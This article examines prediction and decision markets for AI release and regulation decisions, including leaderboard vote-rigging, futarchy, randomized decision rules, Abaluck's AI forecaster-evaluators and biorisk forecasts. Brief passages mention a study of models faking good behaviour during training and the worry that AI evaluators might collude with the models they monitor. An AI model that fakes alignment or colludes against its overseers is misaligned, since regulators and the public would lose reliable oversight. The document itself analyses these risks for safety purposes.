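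The researchers who simulated the attack told Arena about it in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defenses. Arena already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote, looked for malicious users and discarded votes from conversations in which a model revealed its name. It was adding a login and a CAPTCHA. These measures matter because attackers have to wait until the model they want to help comes up. In the simulation, casting several hundred useful votes took tens of thousands of conversations, and a site that limits each user should notice that much activity.

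It is unclear whether bettors have tried this. In the paper, published in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to rig the leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have got past its protections, but Arena disputed the claim, and nobody has confirmed it. Bettors have a clear incentive, because someone who puts $5,000 on a close runner-up at 25 cents a share would collect $20,000 if fake votes put it first.

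Developers can improve their position without fake votes by testing several private versions of a model on Arena and releasing the one that scores best. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score by about 10 points, the top scorer will look about 15 points better than it is. That is more than the 11 points that separated first place from second on 24 November. The Decoder reports that researchers, including Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere Labs, wanted Arena to keep every tested version publicly visible and to limit how many a developer could submit at once. They warned that Arena might otherwise reward clever use of the leaderboard more than better models.

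Exchanges could reduce the gain from rigging by settling contracts on a model's average score over a month instead of its position on one day. Fake votes that raised a model's score by 11 points for the last three days of a 30-day month would raise its average by only 1.1 points. Exchanges could also refund traders when the lead is smaller than the leaderboard's margin of error.

A prediction market could also settle on a source without voters. Kalshi has a contract on which company will have the best coding average on LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models, at 10 a.m. on 31 December 2026. The Taiwanese article *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026) explains that LiveBench rewrites its questions from time to time so that models cannot memorize the answers. In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, about two ahead of OpenAI's best model. To rig this result,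 someone would need to see the questions in advance or tamper with the scoring, which is much harder than casting votes. But the price would still be easy to manipulate. Of the nine companies with contracts, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had no bids, so anyone who posted a small buy order could have set the highest bid for one of them.

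## Using market prices to choose an action

A developer that wants to use prices to decide whether to release a model needs a decision market, in which people trade on each option separately. Robin Hanson proposed the idea in 1999.

### From options to a choice

The developer in the first section would lose $40 million by delaying a release for a month, and expects a successful attack on its safeguards to cause $500 million in damage. It could run a decision market as follows.

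1. The developer lists its options, which are to release the model on 1 March or to spend another month on the safeguards and release it on 1 April.
2. It picks a measure of success that somebody else can check. Here it asks whether an outside auditor will confirm a successful attack by 30 September.
3. It opens one market for each option. Contracts in both markets pay $1 if the auditor confirms an attack, but traders get their money back if the developer takes the other option.
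4. On a day it has announced in advance, the developer compares the prices. If a contract costs 20 cents in the March market and 9 cents in the April market, traders expect the delay to cut the risk by 11 points. That is worth 0.11 × $500 million, or $55 million, so the developer delays.
5. It cancels all trades in the March market and settles the April market when the auditor reports.

Someone who paid 20 cents in the March market gets the 20 cents back, as if she had never traded.

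Ordinary contracts can give the same figures. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of a war that may depend on whether the United States moves its troops. For the developer, one contract would pay $1 if it releases in March, and another would pay $1 if it releases in March and suffers an attack. If they cost 60 and 12 cents, the estimated chance of an attack given a March release is 12/60, or 20%. The method is unreliable for unlikely options. If the contracts cost 5 cents and 1 cent, the estimate is still 20%, but a one-cent error in the second price would change it to 0% or 40%.

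Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes governing a whole country on the same principle. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on its future value with and without each proposed law. A law would pass if market prices clearly implied that it would raise welfare.

In an interview published as Hanania's *Futarchy*, Hanson said that nobody had yet tried conditional markets outside the laboratory. Companies had run perhaps a hundred trials of ordinary prediction markets and found them about as accurate as their existing methods or better, but usually shut them down. He thinks this is because the prices contradict what managers have said in public and then turn out to be right. Managers also form alliances around projects and do not want their support to depend on a price that may change next week.

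### Choosing AI safety projects

Geodesic, an AI safety start-up, announced in *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) that it would use a decision market to choose research projects, which it believed was the first public use of one for this purpose. It was about to mentor teams in MARS, a training program based in Cambridge, England, for new researchers. It had nine proposals from three groups of mentors and room for one project from each group. On 30 September 2025 it opened markets for all nine on Manifold, a play-money site, and gave people about two weeks to trade.

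Research has no share price, so Geodesic chose five measures and planned to pick the project with the highest average price across them.

| Measure | Deadline | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| The team publishes a post on the forum LessWrong that gets at least 50 upvotes within a month | Six months after the research begins | No condition |
| The post gets at least 150 upvotes | One month after posting | Trades cancelled if the first measure fails |
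| The team uploads a paper to a public archive | Nine months after the research begins | No condition |
| One of three leading machine-learning conferences accepts the paper | Six months after the upload | Trades cancelled if there is no paper |
| Other papers cite it at least ten times | One year after the upload | Trades cancelled if there is no paper |

The first winner was "Goal Crystallisation", on whether a model that fakes good behavior throughout training keeps its original goals. The second is on whether language models can monitor their own internal probabilities. The third tests whether models learn which tasks humans can supervise well, and resist applying what they learn on those tasks to others. Geodesic cancelled the trades on the other six projects and locked the markets on the winners until their results come in. If a team takes the full nine months to upload its paper, the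 market on citations will not settle until the second half of 2027.

Good results for all three projects would still not show that the market chose well, because nobody will see how the other six would have done. To find that out, Geodesic would have had to run some of the rejected projects too, ideally ones picked at random. Traders could also influence the measures, since anyone with a LessWrong account who had bet on a project could upvote its post. The number of upvotes also depends on how popular the topic is, as well as how good the work is.

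Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, found a flaw in the scoring. The markets on acceptance and citations counted only if there was a paper, so a project that would probably never produce one could still have high prices in both. In the table, projects A and B are his example, and C and D are a less extreme pair. The total is the sum of the three prices and leaves out the two measures for the forum post.

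| Project | Paper | Acceptance, if there is a paper | Ten citations, if there is a paper | Total | Overall chance of paper, acceptance, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 50 | 180 | 80%, 40%, 40% |
| B | 20 | 100 | 100 | 220 | 20%, 20%, 20% |
| C | 95 | 45 | 45 | 185 | 95%, 43%, 43% |
| D | 75 | 56 | 56 | 187 | 75%, 42%, 42% |

Project B beats A, although A is more likely to succeed on every measure. Geodesic confirmed that its rule would choose B. It said it wanted people to see which project was ahead by quick addition, and that such cases were unlikely because a small team can fairly easily write some paper in nine months. But D also beats C, and D's team has a 75% chance of producing a paper. Multiplying the conditional prices by the chance of a paper would have fixed the problem.

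### When the price reverses the truth

A decision market can also mislead even when its measure is perfect and its traders make no mistakes. Suppose a regulator decides whether to delay the release of each new model. Three in ten models are dangerous. Delay halves every model's risk of an incident, but the regulator has seen private test results and mostly delays the dangerous ones.

| Type of model | Share of models | Chance of an incident without a delay | Chance of an incident with a delay | How often the regulator delays |
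|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe | 70% | 4% | 2% | 10% |

Of 1,000 models, 300 are dangerous. The regulator delays 270 of these, and 54 of the delayed ones have an incident. It also delays 70 safe models, one or two of which have an incident. In total, about 55 of the 340 delayed models have an incident, or 16%. The other 660 models are nearly all safe, and about 37 of them have an incident, or 6%.

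Traders who know all this but cannot see the test results will therefore pay 16 cents for a contract that counts only if the regulator delays, and 6 cents for one that counts only if it does not. Yet delaying every model, rather than none, would reduce the share that have an incident from 15% to 7%. Anyone who read the price difference as the effect of a delay would wrongly conclude that delays cause incidents.

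The prices are correct as forecasts, because a delay is bad news about a model, just as an ambulance outside a house is bad news about the people inside. The regulator wants to know what its decision will cause, but traders are paid to work out what that decision will reveal about the model.

### Dynomight and Hanson

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this problem makes decision markets unsound. One example is a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. A trader might think Musk is a slightly bad chief executive and still expect a lower share price if the board fires him. She may have heard a rumor that the board's chair wants to ruin Musk, and his firing would suggest that the rumor is true and that the chair will do further damage to the company.

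Dynomight argues that the problem remains even when the price makes the decision. A trader might think a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract pays $1 for heads, but purchases are refunded unless other people's trading takes the price above 50 cents. The trader should pay more than 40 cents, because they will get their money back in most of the cases where the others discover that the coin is bad.

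Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can make people always bid what they believe, as long as the market cancels trades on options with low prices. Suppose two traders both think a project has an even chance of reaching a price high enough to go ahead, and a 70% chance of succeeding if it does. If the price is too low, one thinks the project would have had a 10% chance of succeeding, and the other thinks 40%. Their overall estimates are 40% and 55%, but they will pay the same price, because they win or lose money only if the project goes ahead.

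Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replied that he had discussed the problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since 1999. In his account, it arises only if traders set the prices, then new information comes out, and then somebody uses that information to decide. He quotes Dynomight's description of an experiment by Bolton Bailey, the critic of Geodesic's scoring, that followed this order. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always landed tails. The organizer revealed which kind B was a day before trading ended, then flipped whichever coin had the higher price and cancelled the trades on the other. Everyone knew A was more likely to land heads, but they bid B's price far above A's.

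The final prices in that experiment were right because by then everybody knew what B was. Dynomight responded with a version in which the errors can last to the end. Each day there is one chance in 30 that the market closes and one chance in 30 that the organizer reveals B's type. Out of 200 such markets, about 100 will close before the type is revealed. If B has the higher price, the organizer flips it in all of these and gets 59 heads. In the other 100, the organizer reveals B's type first and flips B only in the 59 where it is always heads. That makes 118 heads in 159 flips, so B is worth 74 cents to a trader. By the same arithmetic, a coin B with a 45% chance of being always heads is worth 62 cents and would still be priced above coin A.

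A commenter on Dynomight's essay had argued that people overpay only for options that are unlikely to win. Once an option looks likely to win, buyers can no longer count on a refund, so the best option should end up with the highest price even if the other prices are wrong. This argument fails in the second coin market, where nobody knows when trading will end. If an AI developer is choosing between an improved version of a familiar safeguard and an untested new one, the new one resembles coin B. Its price will be too high if test results might arrive before the decision.

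Hanson accepts that such prices would mislead, and says that an organizer should avoid the sequence of events that produces them. Before each possible decision date, the organizer could open a market with three options (in the example, coin A, coin B and waiting). He also recommends announcing when the decision will be made and letting people with access to the decision-maker's information trade. If the regulator let its officials trade, or published its test results just before the decision, market prices would imply a risk of 40% without a delay and 20% with one for a dangerous model, and 4% and 2% for a safe model. By the first section's figures, a delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least eight points, so the regulator should delay the dangerous model and release the safe one.

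The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants people to run more conditional markets and to treat them like statistics from observational studies rather than experiments. When Dynomight asked whether prices in general converge on what an action would cause, Hanson replied only that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of estimate, and took no position on which kind. Both agree that prices mislead when the decider knows more than the traders, which is the important point for decisions about AI. Developers and regulators usually do know more, and much of what they know comes from confidential tests that they can neither publish nor let their staff trade on.

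### Deciding at random

*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests a remedy that works even when the decider has secrets. A government or company using decision markets would randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. Hanson prefers this to adopting random changes because occasionally failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one.

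In the regulator example, the 5% rule would cancel 17 of the 340 delays. This barely helps, because adding those 17 to the 660 models that the regulator never meant to delay would raise the "no delay" price only from about 5.6 to 6.3 cents. A reader of the post asked whether the market would need to be conditional on the random choice, and it would. A separate contract that applied only to the 17 randomly released models would cost 33 cents, because most of those models are dangerous. The contract for delayed models would still cost 16 cents. Comparing the two prices correctly shows that a delay halves the risk.

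The randomness causes about three extra incidents per 1,000 models, or an average of $1.4 million per decision if each incident does $500 million of damage. It also makes trading less attractive, because the contract on random releases would count for only 17 models in 1,000 and traders would get their money back for the rest. To give a researcher the same expected profit, a sponsor would have to offer a subsidy about 59 times as large, though it would rarely have to pay it.

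### Why honest traders can lose out

Random choice also solves a problem with traders' incentives, which arises even if nobody has secrets from anyone else. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but knows that A's true chance is 70%.

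If she honestly raises A's price to 70%, the manager hires B, the trades on A are cancelled, and she earns nothing. But if she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, she is paid for correcting A's price, and her false trades on B are cancelled. Under Hanson's scoring rule with *b* set to $1,000, she expects to make about $22, and the manager ends up with the worse programmer.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward every honest report only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices are. They then show how to set the payments. If the manager picks an option with probability *d*, the market divides the usual payment for that option by *d*. Let *S* be what an expert would expect to earn from an ordinary prediction market on each programmer. Her expected payment is then

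*d*_A × (*S*_A/*d*_A) + *d*_B × (*S*_B/*d*_B) = *S*_A + *S*_B

The probabilities cancel out, so she cannot gain by changing whom the manager hires. If the manager hires the programmer with the higher price 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the expert's honest correction of A is still worth $22 on average, because she has a one in ten chance of a payment ten times as large. Pushing B from 80% to 69% now costs her $31 on average, so combining the two trades would leave her about $9 worse off than if she had not traded.

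*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that traders do not need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. The guarantee covers only one report at a time, though, so someone who trades repeatedly might still profit by misleading the others and then correcting them.

A sponsor can make the chance of a bad choice small, but must then be ready to pay more. With *b* at $1,000 and prices that start at 50%, the most it can lose is about $6,900 if the least favored option has a 10% chance of being chosen, and about $69,000 if it has a 1% chance. The possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes the drawback that the decision-maker learns which choice is best but cannot always act on it. A hospital choosing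 between two similar AI suppliers could accept that, but a regulator could hardly justify to the public releasing a dangerous model because a random draw selected it.

Researchers have found ways to avoid choosing at random, but each has a drawback. Chen and colleagues show that a single expert can be paid to recommend the best option. For example, a developer could give an adviser a small share of the profit from whatever she recommends. The developer would learn which option she prefers but not how likely each is to succeed, and it would rely on one person. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report without seeing each other's reports. Under certain conditions, their uncertainty about the final choice serves the same purpose as a random choice, so the decision-maker can simply follow the reports. This method rules out a public price that people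 can watch and respond to.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead proposes that people forecast something everyone will observe whichever option is chosen. Before deciding on a release, a developer could hire testers to attack the model for a week and let people trade on whether the testers will succeed. The market would settle even if the developer delayed the model. But a week of testing may not show what thousands of attackers could do in six months, so the developer would have to judge how closely the two are related.

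### Forecasts that trigger a pause

A regulator that doesn't want to compare prices for every decision could set a level of risk in advance and step in when a forecast reaches it. The economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes such a system in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, using AI forecasters instead of traders.

A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting programs, which Abaluck calls evaluators, from different AI models. They could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each would independently forecast the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming the developer continued with its current plans. If the forecasts rose too high, the developer would have to pause while people audited it thoroughly. It could resume once the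 forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

The purpose of using forecasts is to act before a model has shown that it is dangerous. Many existing safety policies wait until a model passes or fails a test, and Abaluck argues that tests may measure the wrong abilities or come too late. Each forecast would have to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi. One example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI publicly releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The incident would count only if access to the model was a substantial cause.

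The evaluators would run on secure computers and send out only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Abaluck worries that the evaluators might collude with the models they are watching, so developers would not know which models the regulator was using. Developers who hid information would face fines, a ban on training models or criminal charges. Abaluck would also feed market prices into the forecasts, including prices from developers' internal staff markets.

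In June, Abaluck thought that the best human forecasters were better than AI, and wanted them to supplement the evaluators until AI caught up. AI systems seem to have caught up on ForecastBench by July, but that benchmark does not test whether a program can read a million lines of a company's code and notice a danger. The proposal calls for tests on frequent events first. For example, the evaluators could forecast release dates, test scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents, and the agency could compare their Brier scores with those of outsiders who lacked the private files.

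Abaluck leaves the trigger level mostly open, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. The proposal would combine different risks by a rule fixed in advance, perhaps by taking the largest. That rule could miss a high overall risk. If three independent disasters each had a 6% chance, the chance of at least one would be 17%, but the rule would give 6%, below a 10% trigger.

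### Why a working trigger can hide the risk

An ordinary market probability makes a poor trigger, because traders take the regulator's response into account. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of causing a serious incident this year if its developer carries on, and a 2% chance if the developer pauses. The regulator has promised to order a pause whenever the price is above 10 cents. If the price is 15 cents, the regulator orders a pause, so the contract is worth only 2 cents and traders sell it. At 2 cents there is no pause, so the contract is worth 15 cents and traders buy it.

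The price can settle only if traders are unsure what the regulator will do. If they think there is a chance *π* of a pause, the contract is worth 15 − 13*π* cents, which equals 10 when *π* is 38%. So the price would stay near the 10-cent trigger, and the regulator would pause the model about two times in five. The regulator would see almost the same price for a far more dangerous model, with a 40% risk if the developer carries on and 2% if it pauses, although the chance of a pause would then be 79%.

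Forecasters who do not trade also take expected policy responses into account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, some respondents thought AI was less likely to kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. If a government took these low forecasts as a reason not to write the rules, the forecasts would be too low.

Abaluck's evaluators avoid this circularity by forecasting what will happen if the developer carries on. A market could do the same with a contract that pays $1 if an incident happens and refunds everyone if there is a pause. Traders would value it at 15 cents however likely they thought a pause was, and the regulator would see that the risk exceeded its trigger.

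But the regulator would then order the pause, and the traders would get their money back. Suppose an engineer knows that the risk is 15% when this contract costs 5 cents, and the market maker's *b* is $1,000. If she raises the price to 9.9 cents, the developer carries on and she expects to make $57. If she raises it to 15 cents, the developer pauses and she makes nothing. She does best by stopping just below the trigger, so the regulator never gets the warning. Chen and colleagues' theorem describes this problem. Their solution would require the regulator to ignore a 15% forecast now and then, perhaps one time in fifty, and to pay traders fifty times as much when it did. The regulator might do that for a data leak, but nobody should do it for a disaster that could kill millions.

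The condition also does not solve the problem of private information. A regulator that can override the trigger will let a developer proceed mainly when the regulator's private information is reassuring. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the "no delay" contract cost 6 cents, below a 10% trigger, even though 15% of the models would have had an incident if none had been delayed.

AI evaluators would do better than traders on both counts. They would not earn money from trades, so they would gain nothing by keeping a forecast just under the trigger. They would also see much the same files as the regulator, so its decision would reveal less to them. But if every forecast above 10% leads to a pause, nobody finds out whether those forecasts were right. An evaluator that always overestimated the risk would stop a lot of harmless work, and its mistakes would not show up in its score on disasters.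 The regulator would have to judge it by its forecasts of frequent, minor events.

A high forecast of the risk without a pause would show that some action was needed, but not which one. Choosing an action would take a separate forecast for each possible remedy. Abaluck acknowledges that a regulator would ideally know how each possible rule would change the risk, but thinks that such forecasts would depend too much on the details of the rule.

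### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such forecasts for one danger, that AI will help someone cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities, and again assuming that certain safeguards were in place. The table shows the median expert's answers, from the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

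| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from getting around their safeguards, and the law makes sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

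A regulator could use the last two rows directly. In a world where AI had made influenza that easy to produce, the two measures would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, preventing at least 850 expected deaths a year. No market would give this comparison, because traders would wait years for an unlikely payout and would get their money back if the world turned out differently. But the forecasts have the same weakness as the conditional prices. Governments that pass strict laws on synthetic DNA probably take epidemics seriously in other ways too, which may explain some of the difference between the rows.

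Most participants expected the second row's condition, AI matching the virologists, to be met only after 2030. But the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already met it by April 2025. Read literally, the table then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters and experts for another project, the median forecast was again 0.3%. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the new question was slightly different and also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. But a regulator that had promised to act when AI passed the test would have acted on a forecast that the later group did not share.

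The later project also shows how evidence can improve such forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the AI models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecast was that 12% of the first group and 27% of the second would complete all three tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so AI gave no measurable help. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while the virologists expected 30% and 40%.

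Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked how people's forecasts would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a large effect. The median would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeeded, against 5% of those without, and to 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, though forecasters have underestimated AI before.

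A repeated trial of novices using AI for laboratory work would be a better trigger for government action than the price of a contract on an epidemic. The government could announce that if a quarter of the novices succeed, it will require DNA sellers to screen their customers. People could trade on the trial's result, and their contracts would settle whether or not the government acted, so they would have no reason to hold the price below the trigger. The new rule also would not change the trial's result, because the laboratory work comes first. But the trial would have to be repeated often, since the models in the first one are already far out of date, and a trial of novices would not detect AI that mainly helped people with laboratory training.
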